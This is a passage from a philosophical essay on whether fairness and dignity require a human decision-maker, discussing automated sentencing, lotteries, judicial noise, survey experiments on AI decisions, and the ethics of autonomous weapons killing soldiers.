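If courts let the woman in the matched cases choose between a judge and the sentencing system, she would want to know how each would handle her case. She might ask whether she would see the evidence, whether she could answer it, and what she could do about a mistake. People who don't mind who decides usually still care about these things. So it matters whether a procedure can be fair without a person making the decision.

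### What a fair procedure includes

In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York couldn't stop someone's welfare payments without holding a hearing first. Lawyers have argued ever since about how much procedure different decisions call for. In 1975 the federal judge Henry Friendly listed eleven possible elements, including the right to call witnesses and the right to a lawyer. Most lists contain some version of these six:

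- Notice: the person learns in time that a decision is coming and what it will depend on.
- A hearing: she can give evidence and argue her side before the decision.
- Impartiality: whoever decides has no stake in the result and hasn't settled it beforehand.
- Consistency: similar cases get similar results.
- Reasons: she learns why the decision went the way it did.
- Appeal: she can take the decision to someone or something with the power to change it.

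A machine can give notice, and computers already print most official letters. Between 2013 and 2015 a computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency flagged tens of thousands of people for fraud, most of them wrongly. The agency sent many questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as a reason to find them guilty. This was terrible notice, but an official could have sent the questions the same way.

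Impartiality may be easier for a machine than for a person. In 1927 the Supreme Court overturned a conviction by an Ohio mayor who earned money each time he found someone guilty. Software earns nothing from a verdict, but its owner might, as when a company runs speed cameras for a share of the fines. The two sides in a case may also differ in how well they understand AI, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) asks how courts could stop this from giving one side an unfair advantage. Courts already have a similar problem, because some people can afford better lawyers.

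Language models can write reasons for a decision, although the reasons that a model or a judge gives are not always the real ones. Appeals are harder to automate, because running the same software on the same file again would usually repeat the mistake. A court could use a second system that different people had built from different data, much as an appeal goes to different judges from the one who held the trial.

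Or the appeal could go to a human. The legal columnist David Lat, who was about to contest a traffic ticket, wrote that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". He suggested that courts try this in minor cases if everyone agrees, perhaps with a right of appeal to a human judge. A human judge probably wouldn't make the same mistakes as the software, which is a good reason for such an appeal even if nothing is wrong with automated decisions in themselves.

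### When nobody decides

A procedure can be fair even when nobody decides the result. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in a public health insurance programme. Some 90,000 put their names down, and the state chose among them by lottery. The philosopher John Broome explains why this can be fair. When people have equally strong claims to something they can't share, some of them must go without. A lottery gives each of them an equal chance, which is the closest they can come to an equal share.

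The draw does have to be random. For the American draft lottery of 1969, officials put the birth dates into capsules month by month and mixed them badly. Men born in December tended to get low numbers, which meant an early call-up. They had good reason to complain about the procedure, even though nobody had singled them out.

In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, tossed a coin to decide whether a defendant would spend twenty or thirty days in jail. The defendant won and got twenty. The authorities later barred Friess from serving as a judge, partly because of the coin toss. The defendant had no reason to complain about his sentence, but people could still object to how Friess had chosen it.

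A lottery seems fair when people have equal claims to something they can't share, and when losing implies nothing about the loser. Places at a popular school often meet these conditions. Asylum decisions don't, because a person fleeing torture has a stronger claim than someone who isn't in danger. Prison sentences don't meet them either, because defendants aren't competing for a limited supply of short sentences, and the length of a sentence implies something about what the offender did.

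The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that criminal punishment already depends on luck. If two people shoot at their enemies with the same intention and equally good aim, the one who hits may get a much longer sentence than the one who misses. Lewis compared this to a lottery and wasn't sure whether it was unjust. But in his example luck affects what the offender has done, which a court still has to judge, whereas drawing a sentence by lot replaces the court's judgment with chance.

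Lotteries show that a fair procedure doesn't always need a human decision-maker. If it ever needs one, it does so only when the decision depends on something about the particular person, and in those cases the person usually wants a hearing.

### Why people want a hearing

On one theory, hearings matter because they make decisions more accurate. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability payments without first giving him a hearing. The court weighed what he stood to lose, how much a hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the extra procedure would cost. On this theory, if software could decide just as accurately from the written record, a hearing would add nothing.

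The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the court had paid too little attention to dignity. He argued that people can lose self-respect when they have no part in decisions about themselves, and that they distinguish losing from being treated unfairly. Theories like his are called dignitary theories. In *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985), Mashaw included equality, predictability, participation and privacy among the values that procedures should protect. A machine might protect some of these better than an official. A man claiming disability benefits might rather type the embarrassing details into a form than explain them to a stranger.

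The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron connects hearings to the idea of law itself. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes his claim that law treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how its rules apply to them. An inspector can condemn a derelict building without a hearing because the building has no perspective. On Waldron's view, a court that sentenced the woman without listening to her would be treating her too much like the building, even if she had nothing to say that would change the result.

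Accuracy and dignity are hard to separate in practice. In 1969 the English judge Robert Megarry defended holding hearings even when the answer seems obvious. He warned of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", which is a point about accuracy. But he also mentioned the resentment people feel when they lose without a chance to influence the decision. The accuracy theory can explain some of this resentment, because refusing to listen to someone often implies they have nothing useful to say.

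The need for accurate decisions doesn't seem to fully explain why people expect a hearing. Suppose a school has a clear recording of a boy setting fire to a shed. Most people would still expect the head teacher to talk to him before expelling him, and not only to find out whether he had an excuse. A dignitary theory explains this expectation better.

Unlike the accuracy theory, dignitary theories also allow a complaint about an automated sentence that is correct. But the woman did have a hearing of some kind, since the system took in her evidence and arguments. To complain about the procedure, she would have to explain why that wasn't enough.

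### Whether the hearer has to understand

A person judged by a machine might say that nobody understood her. Fuller thought that a trial lets people take part in a decision in a special way, by presenting evidence and arguments, and that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the trial. Chen and colleagues conclude that an automated trial is a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines can't respond to reasons.

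A hearing requires someone to listen, as well as a chance to talk. In 2008 the High Court of Australia ordered a new trial for two men convicted of drug offences because the judge had repeatedly fallen asleep. The case doesn't show that a defendant is entitled to an attentive judge for its own sake, since the jury decided the verdict and one concern was that the sleeping judge had distracted the jurors. But it does give an example of a hearing in which the judge, while asleep, wasn't listening to the defendants.

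Simple software can be just as unresponsive. If a form has no space for the one fact that matters, the person filling it in has little chance to be heard. The same is true when an official refuses to consider anything outside the form.

Understanding might just mean seeing what follows from what someone says. If the woman explains that she is the only person who can lift her disabled mother out of bed, a good decision-maker will realise that prison would hurt the mother too. Chen and colleagues doubted that machines had this kind of understanding. They cited tests in which adding ungrammatical distractions to a passage reduced some programs' accuracy from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent. But the tests date from 2017, and language models have since become much better at following an argument. If understanding requires only this, a court could test whether a system understands her.

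In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced an AI arbitrator that lets the parties check whether it has understood them. It handles construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. It summarises their arguments, and they can say whether the summary is right before it drafts a decision. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator hasn't properly understood them. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision. The AAA emphasises that AI alone never decides a case.

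Judges could also summarise each side's arguments and ask for corrections before deciding, but they seldom do. If a sentencing system did this, the woman would have better evidence that it had taken in her arguments than most defendants have about their judges.

She might still feel that nobody had heard her. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported an experiment in which people described a difficult situation and received a reply. People felt more heard when AI had written the reply than when another person had, but less heard if they were told it came from AI. So they seem to want something besides a perceptive reply, perhaps for another person to have thought about them. That is a wish for recognition, and someone would need to show that a fair hearing has to satisfy it.

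### Noise

Human decision-makers are often inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. A court is noisy if it gives similar offenders very different sentences, and biased if it gives everyone too long a sentence.

They describe a study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was 7 years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of about 3.8 years over the same offender. Some judges were generally harsher than others, which Kahneman and his co-authors call level noise. Judges also disagreed about which offenders deserved the harshest treatment. This is pattern noise, and it means that a usually lenient judge might be unusually hard on fraudsters, for example. Total noise, which the book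 calls system noise, combines them:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the study, level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2.4 years. Together they give system noise of about 3.4 years.

The judges were reading short descriptions, and they might have agreed more about real defendants. Other researchers compared the real sentences of judges who got their cases at random. Two judges' average sentences typically differed by about 4.9 months before the federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987, and by about 3.9 months afterwards. But these averages don't show pattern noise, because a judge who is too harsh on one offender and too lenient on another can have the same average as everyone else. Two judges' sentences for the same offender could therefore differ by much more than a few months.

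A court could reduce noise without machines by having several judges decide independently and averaging their answers. If their errors are independent, noise falls with the square root of the number of judges, so four judges would halve it. Few courts could afford to do that for every sentence. A system with no random element gives the same answer to the same file every time, at almost no extra cost.

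But the answer may be wrong every time. Suppose four years is the right sentence for an offence. One court gives half its offenders three years and the other half five, while an automated system gives all of them five. The book measures overall error as the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, and by that measure the two are equally inaccurate. But they seem unfair in different ways. An offender who gets five years from the noisy court can point to someone who got three for the same offence, while the system gives everyone the same extra year.

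Noise gives the woman a reason to worry about the judge. If the court assigned him at random, chance helped determine her sentence before he had read anything about her. Chance isn't a fair way to settle how long someone spends in prison, even if every defendant was equally likely to get a harsh judge.

Kahneman and his co-authors accept that reducing noise can harm dignity, because people want to be treated as individuals. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) report a similar wish from five workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of morally complex judgments. Woodruff and her colleagues introduce the term "negotiability" for the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around a system.

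But room to negotiate can also make decisions inconsistent, as when an official bends a rule for a sympathetic applicant and not for the next one. There may be a good reason for the difference, but it is often hard to tell from outside.

### Experiments with human and machine judges

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in Britain about invented cases of decisions made by computers, such as an insurer's computer denying a driver the cheapest price. Several people found the decisions impersonal or undignified. One complained that "there's no sense of negotiation" and suggested that the fair thing might be to decide completely at random.

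Binns and colleagues then ran online studies with 325 and 65 people to compare different ways of explaining an automated decision. The type of explanation mattered mainly when people saw several types side by side. Every decision in the research came from a computer, so the results can't show whether people would have minded less if a human had made the same decision. The online studies included questions about fairness and understanding but left out those about respectful treatment, partly because people had found them hard to apply to a computer.

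In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man, John Smith, who was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. In the algorithm's hearing, a computer transcribed what John said, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.

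On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when the algorithm decided. A hearing and an easily understood decision each raised the rating by 0.30 points. In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. This time the rating was 0.58 points lower for the algorithm, about a tenth of the scale's range, while a hearing and an understandable decision again added about 0.3 points each.

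The hearing helped the algorithm's rating about as much as it helped the human's, so people didn't think speaking to a machine was pointless. An algorithm with a hearing and an understandable decision got about the same rating as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that human judges have no irreducible advantage in fairness. But the judge in the matched cases also gave the woman a hearing and reasons, and people still preferred the human when the procedures were the same.

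The stakes didn't make a clear difference. People rated the algorithm 0.35 points lower than the human for the refund and 0.56 points lower for the prison sentence, but the difference between those two gaps could easily have been due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

Chen and colleagues tried to explain the preference for humans. They attributed 29 per cent of the gap in the larger experiment to beliefs about accuracy and 27 per cent to beliefs about thoroughness. They attributed another 12 per cent to whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective, and only 2 per cent to whether John had a chance to speak. These figures leave almost a third of the gap unexplained and depend on strong assumptions that Chen and colleagues acknowledge they can't check.

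The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate, but many readers evidently didn't believe this about the algorithm. Some of the readers' preference for human judges may therefore have been a preference for better decisions.

### Job seekers, workers and patients

People may react differently when they imagine a decision about themselves. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. The systems had randomly chosen features, and each feature changed how likely people were to choose a system:

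| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides after AI screens applicants, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
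| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 points |

People valued involving a human about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued the independent audit for bias least. New York City's law on hiring software nevertheless requires an audit, but it doesn't require employers to provide an alternative process, only to explain how applicants can request one.

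The experiment also suggests that people want an appeal for more than correcting mistakes. They valued it about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants, although there would be more mistakes to correct at the higher rate. Having a human involved didn't become more valuable as errors increased either. It was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest.

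This is evidence against the theory that people want only accuracy, but Wang and colleagues mention other explanations. People may have expected an employer with a bad system to run bad appeals, or taken the existence of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested. The error rate also covered only qualified applicants, so someone worried about his qualifications might have hoped a human would give him a chance anyway.

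Sarah Bankins, Paul Formosa and colleagues asked about respect more directly in two experiments published in 2022, one on decisions about workers and the other on medical diagnoses and the allocation of scarce treatment. In both, people generally thought a human decision-maker treated them with more respect than an AI did. But they also felt more respected when the decision went in their favour. On some measures, workers even preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a human.

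Disappointment can therefore feel like disrespect. In the medical experiment, when the decision was about who got scarce treatment, people's sense of being treated respectfully depended more on the outcome than on the decision-maker. For diagnoses, the decision-maker mattered more. A doctor who gives a patient bad news fairly and kindly hasn't disrespected him, even if he feels disrespected.

These results are all early. Participants reacted to descriptions of decisions rather than to a working AI judge. Chen and colleagues also ran their experiments before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot. Experience with newer systems might make people more comfortable with automated decisions or more aware of the mistakes.

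### What feelings of disrespect can show

Suppose better experiments found that most people felt disrespected by automated sentences, even when they believed the sentences were as good as a judge's. To the extent that disrespect depends on convention, as the insult of losing a personal hearing may, these feelings would be good evidence that automated sentencing is disrespectful, much as the way people use a word is good evidence of what it means.

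A convention can rest on a mistake, though. In the 1920s some men would have felt insulted if a woman had sentenced them, even if a male judge would have given them the same term for the same reasons. Their feelings were evidence of how their society regarded women, but the men had no right to a male judge. Someone who objects to automated sentencing because of convention must therefore show that this convention deserves more protection than that one did. If it persists only because people wrongly think machines are less accurate, it might be better to correct them.

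Feelings are weaker evidence for Susienka's kind of argument, that an automated sentence would fail to respect someone whatever the local conventions. They may still count for something, because philosophers often rely on their own intuitions about invented cases, and there is no obvious reason to trust a few philosophers more than thousands of other people. But most people in these experiments were reacting to a short story, and their reactions may have depended on beliefs about accuracy or on whether they liked the result.

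People can also feel respected when they aren't. Chen and colleagues worry that a government could have a machine hold long hearings that never changed the outcome, or give people comforting but false explanations. Defendants might leave such a court satisfied, but they would still have been deceived. So even if people came to like automated courts, that wouldn't prove the courts treated them with respect.

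Even if these attitudes are mistaken, governments have a practical reason to care about them. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If automated sentencing made people less willing to obey the law, that could be a good reason to keep human judges. But the purpose would be to protect the public from crime, so the woman would have no special complaint if the government ignored that reason.

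## Killing: whether a machine's decision to kill violates dignity

If it ever matters that a person makes the decision, it should matter when the decision is to kill. Unlike the woman in the matched cases, who can appeal her four-year sentence and will one day leave prison, a soldier killed by a machine had no hearing and can't appeal. In 2019 António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement politically unacceptable and morally repulsive.

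Some of this revulsion comes from fear of mistakes, which we can set aside by comparing two killings that differ only in who or what decides. Suppose a sentry is guarding an ammunition depot, and the laws of war allow the enemy to attack him. In one case an enemy pilot decides to kill him, and in the other an autonomous weapon does. Either way, he dies at the same moment from the same kind of missile, and nobody else is hurt. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and is complex enough to leave some uncertainty about whom it will attack and why. The sentry has a special complaint about such a weapon only if being killed by it wrongs him in a way that being killed by the pilot wouldn't.

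### The first dignity objections

The American philosopher Peter Asaro and the South African human rights lawyer Christof Heyns made early versions of the objection. In 2012 Asaro argued that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular killing legitimate. He drew on due process, which requires someone to consider the case against a person before killing him.

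Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, told its Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so shouldn't have the power of life and death over people. He later added that autonomous weapons treat people as mere targets, and that someone facing one can't appeal to his killer's humanity.

Mortality seems the least important of these points. A drone pilot in Nevada is mortal, but he is in no danger from the sentry he kills, and it is hard to see how the pilot's mortality makes the sentry's death more dignified.

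Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that other writers have criticised the reliance on dignity in arguments against autonomous weapons. One reason for doubt is that war is full of undignified deaths. Sparrow points out that, under the ethics of war, soldiers may use weapons that leave their enemies dying of burns or bleeding to death in the mud. So anyone who objects on grounds of dignity needs to explain why respect for an enemy allows a soldier to kill him but not to let a machine decide to kill him.

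### Fighting an enemy as a person

Sparrow takes his account from *War and Massacre*, an essay the philosopher Thomas Nagel published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Nagel wanted to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong even when they would save lives overall. He started with smaller conflicts. A passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but he shouldn't mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres, because those attacks have nothing to do with the fare.

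Nagel concluded that whatever someone intentionally does to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and that the other person should be able to recognise this. A soldier can meet this condition while shooting at another soldier, because he is responding to the threat the other man poses. Nagel thought the bombing of Hiroshima did not meet it, because nobody could decently have told the people there that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

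On Nagel's view, killing someone can be compatible with respecting him. Sparrow infers that such respect requires a relationship between two people, however hostile, in which the attacker acknowledges the target's humanity and the facts that make him a legitimate target. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon selects the sentry. He writes that "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the sentry should live or die.

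Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, read Nagel differently. They think he cared mostly about why an attacker picks someone. Soldiers treat the sentry with respect if they attack him because he chose to fight, but not if they attack him because of his ethnic group or because he happens to be in a certain area. A good enough machine could pick out soldiers for being soldiers. Nagel was writing in 1972, so he must have assumed that a human would do the picking, but he had no reason to argue for it.

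Human attackers don't always meet Nagel's condition either. In Pakistan, American officials approved drone strikes on men whose names they didn't know, because the men's behaviour fitted a pattern. It is hard to believe that those officials addressed each man as a subject.

### Artillery, mines and cruise missiles

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They had their own doubts about autonomous weapons, since they and Bradley Strawser had argued earlier that machines can't act for the right reasons. But they think Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, and that either all these weapons are disrespectful or none is. Gunners who shell a distant position usually don't know who is in it. If the sentry's death is disrespectful because nobody decided that he in particular should die, so are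 most deaths from artillery.

Sparrow had recognised this difficulty in his article, where he mentions an officer who launches a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away, and mines that kill whoever sets them off. He concedes that if someone can respect the people he kills with these weapons, a commander can probably also respect the people an autonomous weapon kills, provided that the autonomous weapon is only a tool. He also said in Ethics & International Affairs that anyone who thinks certain older weapons choose whom to kill should accept that autonomous weapons have existed for a long time.

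There are other options besides all and none, though. More than 160 countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although mainly because mines maim civilians long after a war. Sparrow suggests that the comparison might make people more uneasy about familiar weapons rather than less uneasy about new ones. Weapons may also differ in how much their users have judged about the people they kill. An artillery officer has at least judged that the people in a particular trench that morning are enemies, while a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon for a week has judged much less about anyone it kills.

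Sparrow also doubts that every autonomous weapon is only a tool. The more supporters praise these weapons' ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that they only carry out their users' intentions. Skerker and colleagues answer with a dilemma. If the weapon isn't a full moral agent, they doubt it can interrupt the relationship between the commander and the sentry. If it is one, it can acknowledge the sentry's humanity itself, so the relationship isn't missing.

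The first half of the dilemma isn't conclusive. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a crowd is responsible if it bites someone, but he hasn't aimed it at that person in particular. So something that isn't a moral agent can leave its owner responsible for an injury without putting him in any relationship with the victim. An autonomous weapon might do the same, but so might a mine, which makes Jenkins and Purves's comparison relevant again.

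### Vermin and corpses

Sparrow's other argument applies even if the weapon is only a tool. He thinks respect for an enemy depends partly on convention, and that by current conventions, exposing people to death by robot treats them "like vermin". He compares this to mutilating an enemy's corpse, which people regard as a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead man, even though it causes him no suffering. What counts as mutilation may change, but Sparrow thinks the duty to respect the dead is much less likely to. As evidence of current conventions, he cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people.

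With this argument Sparrow moves from claiming an absence of respect to claiming actual disrespect, but he admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics of these weapons might like. Skerker and colleagues want the survey examined critically before anyone treats it as decisive. People who tell a pollster that they dislike killer robots may be thinking of malfunctions or films. Skerker and colleagues also point out that poison gas and napalm, which many people regard as evil in themselves, are cruel to the people they hit, while an autonomous weapon needn't be.

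Sparrow's *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), a rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, discusses what makes a weapon evil in itself. Against the common explanation that nobody can use such a weapon without hitting civilians, he observes that an army can lay mines on marked and fenced ground. He finds the suffering such weapons cause a more persuasive explanation, but thinks that what accepted weapons do to people undermines it too. If he is right, cruelty can't distinguish poison gas from accepted weapons. He adds in a note that using an evil weapon is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives. A 2020 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, argues that the usual objections don't show autonomous weapons to be inherently evil, though it accepts that the weapons create their own moral hazards.

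Jenkins and Purves think respect may even be a reason to use the machine. They think sending an autonomous weapon is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect if an army could permissibly send soldiers on the same mission and the weapon would kill fewer civilians. They also mention an argument that societies exploit soldiers by passing moral responsibility on to people in a vulnerable position. Machines could spare soldiers that burden, and the soldiers might be relieved, though Susienka might consider it a loss.

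According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow replied that it is a mistake to consider only the civilians the weapon spares. That seems right. An army that tortured prisoners to avoid shelling a village would still fail to respect the prisoners, even though it showed concern for the villagers. The sentry's case is less clear, because the machine does nothing to his body that the pilot wouldn't have done. A commander who chose the machine to protect villagers near the depot could give the sentry that reason without implying anything about his worth.

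Convention is also an unstable basis for a ban. Sparrow accepts that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to these weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and using them would then no longer be disrespectful. If a ban succeeds, he expects outrage at killing by robots to grow. But conventions can weaken quickly when people are afraid. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia.

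Sparrow's later essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited*, moves from autonomous weapon systems to "autonomous military operations", according to its subtitle. This wider subject makes it harder to call the machine only a tool. A commander who sends one weapon to one depot can say that he attacked the people there. If machines also choose which depots to attack and when, it is less clear which human attacked the sentry.

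### What soldiers have agreed to

Skerker and colleagues agree with Sparrow that a machine's inability to acknowledge its target's humanity is a moral problem, but they explain it by what soldiers owe one another. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to kill and are equally open to attack, whichever side is in the right. Their argument has six steps:

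1. People have a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and so give up certain rights to the officials who serve them. A foreign police officer who acts properly doesn't violate a tourist's rights by giving her orders, for example.
2. Similarly, each soldier gives up the right not to be a target for enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gains permission to attack them in return.
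3. People can give up rights in this way only to beings that can have duties. Such beings have interests of their own, understand the value of human life and can hold back for moral reasons.
4. A machine can't have duties, even if it behaves just as a responsible soldier would, because it has no personal projects and no sense of its own mortality.
5. A soldier can't pass his permission on to something that is incapable of having duties.
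6. So a commander who uses an autonomous weapon against the sentry breaks the terms on which soldiers may attack one another, and thereby disrespects him.

Skerker and colleagues support the fifth step with examples from civilian life. An accountant may look at a client's financial records, but that doesn't permit him to send them to another firm. An executive can't let his seven-year-old daughter make his decisions in a negotiation. Ordinary weapons are different, because a soldier who fires a rifle or a long-range missile still chooses the target himself. Mines fit this distinction less well, since a mine may kill someone years after a soldier laid it.

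They want to explain why people who accept the moral equality of combatants recoil from killing by machines, not to prove that combatants are equal. Philosophers such as Jeff McMahan reject this equality and think that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause lack their opponents' permission to kill. On McMahan's view, the sentry is open to attack because he takes part in an unjust war, not because of an arrangement with the other side. This makes it harder to see why the arrangement's terms should protect him from a machine.

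The argument depends heavily on its third step. Two companies can agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, even though a coin has no duties. Skerker and colleagues could answer that the companies give permission to each other, not to the coin. But soldiers might likewise permit enemy commanders to use autonomous weapons, without anyone having to give the weapons rights. Soldiers might even have reason to agree to this if machines took more prisoners than frightened people do.

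Skerker and colleagues recognise that a lack of permission doesn't fully explain the horror of being hunted by a robot. A terrorist also has no permission to kill soldiers, but being killed by one seems to arouse a very different emotion. One of the three says in a footnote that he doesn't share this special aversion to robots.

### A pilot or a program

Suppose a pilot can fly a drone by remote control or switch it to autonomous mode. The drone kills a sentry and then crashes, destroying the only record of which mode it was in. The sentry's comrades saw the attack and one of them filmed it, but the film doesn't show whether a person or a program decided to kill him. If the dignity objection is right, whether he was seriously wronged depends on a setting that none of them could see.

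He could have suffered such a wrong even so, because wrongs often leave no trace. A husband can betray his wife without her ever finding out, and a planning official who refuses an application out of spite can write the same letter an honest colleague would have written.

The drone is a bigger problem for the argument from convention. If killing by machine is an insult because of what people take it to mean, it is odd that nobody could tell whether an insult had occurred. Sparrow could again reply that a soldier who secretly mutilates a corpse still expresses contempt, because he knows what the act means. But a pilot who switched to autonomous mode because the radio link was failing may not have felt or meant any contempt, so the insult would have to come from the convention alone.

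A drone pilot who sees a grey shape on a screen and has four seconds to decide may give the sentry hardly more thought than the judge gave the woman when signing her sentence unread. Someone who thinks dignity requires a human decision would therefore have to ask for more than a person at the controls, and would also have to condemn much of the killing that people do.

### What the victim would want

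The sentry loses the same years of life whether a human or a machine decides to kill him. Who decides may still matter to him, because a murdered man has been wronged, unlike a man who dies in a rockfall, even though both lose as much.

If the sentry could choose beforehand, he might prefer a human enemy. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers, partly because a man in that state seemed to him a fellow creature and not a fascist. A machine that followed the laws of war perfectly could have killed the man, because he was still an enemy soldier. But frightened or vengeful people also shoot enemies who are trying to surrender, and a machine can wait before firing because it has no life to lose. If the sentry cared only about surviving, his choice would depend on which enemy was less likely to kill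 him.

In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship. They could hope to survive because a person was watching the pictures. Sparrow thought in 2016 that it would be very hard for machines to recognise surrender, or to detect that a man was too badly wounded to fight. This is a serious objection to using such machines, but it would disappear if engineers solved the problem.

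Civilians near the depot may have a preference too. The historian Brian Williams claims that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that consent of this kind is in many ways coerced, because the attackers make people choose between two dangers. He is right that their preference can't justify an attack. But if an attack is justified anyway, their preference seems relevant to how the attackers carry it out. Similarly, police planning a hostage rescue should care which plan the hostages would prefer, even though the hostages never agreed to be taken.

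People's preference for the machine doesn't show that letting it decide respects them. A prisoner may choose to beg on his knees rather than be shot, and the begging is still humiliating. If the sentry would choose the machine because it was more likely to spare him, that shows he values his life more than having a human decide, as nearly everyone does.

### Courts and hospitals

The attackers don't know the sentry, may have only seconds to decide, and don't ask for his side of the story. If they still owe him a human decision, it might seem clearer that a court owes the woman one, since it has time to hear her and will keep dealing with her afterwards.

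But the same differences strengthen the case for automating her sentence. The attack may be the only thing the enemy does to the sentry, so if nobody addresses him then, nobody ever will. The woman still deals with other people in court even if a system sets her term. An appeal court can also shorten her sentence, while nobody can undo the sentry's death.

The argument about soldiers' rights is also weaker in court. An autonomous weapon both selects the sentry and kills him, whereas the system would only set the length of a defendant's sentence and human officials would still lock her up. It is therefore harder to object that she gives up her liberty only to officials who can have duties. She could still compare the court to the accountant and complain that it passed on a judgment it was supposed to make itself. But a legislature that openly adopted the system would be more like an accountant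 who told his clients in advance that another firm would see their records.

An automated death sentence would be closer to the sentry's case. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made death the automatic penalty for first-degree murder. The main opinion held that respect for humanity required a court to consider each offender's character and record before imposing death, and that the law treated offenders as a faceless mass. In 1991 the court declined to apply the same requirement to a mandatory life sentence, so American law treats execution as a special case. But the objection in 1976 was that the law ignored facts about the person, which a machine could take into account. Anyone who still objects to the machine needs an argument like Sparrow's or Susienka's.

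In medicine, an automated decision can lead to someone's death without seeming to insult him. Since 2002, a formula based on blood tests has largely determined the order in which American patients get livers from dead donors. Some patients die because the formula ranked others above them, but few people would say it treats them like vermin. Nagel's principle is about what people intentionally do to one another, and nobody is attacking a patient on a waiting list. His doctor can also explain his place on the list and go on treating him.

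Suppose a hospital let a program switch off a patient's ventilator whenever his chances fell below a certain level. Most people would be appalled, even if his doctors would have stopped the treatment at the same moment. They would object partly because no doctor had talked to the family first, but the hospital could arrange that conversation and still leave the decision to the program. If the family then accepted the decision as correct but still objected that no person had made it, their complaint would be close to the one Sparrow makes on the sentry's behalf.

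## Weight: whether there is a right to a human decision, and what could outweigh it

Suppose the family at the hospital is right that a human decision is worth something even when a program would have made the same one. The hospital still doesn't know how much it is worth. If the program saved more patients, it might be the better choice even so, and the family could have a real complaint without having had a right to a doctor's decision. Likewise, the woman with the four-year sentence could have a real complaint without having had a right to a human decision.

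### Four grounds for a right

Huq asked what could support a legal right to a human decision when a government grants people benefits or coerces them. He considered accuracy, the person's participation, what the state owes her, and effects on the whole system.

Accuracy is a doubtful ground for a right to a human decision, because courts don't guarantee anyone a correct one. A criminal court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, rather than certainty, accepts that it will convict some innocent people. Huq reads American law as entitling people only to a system that keeps mistakes acceptably rare overall. He also thinks the evidence mostly favours machines at tasks that both people and machines can do, so a right based on accuracy might be a right to a machine decision.

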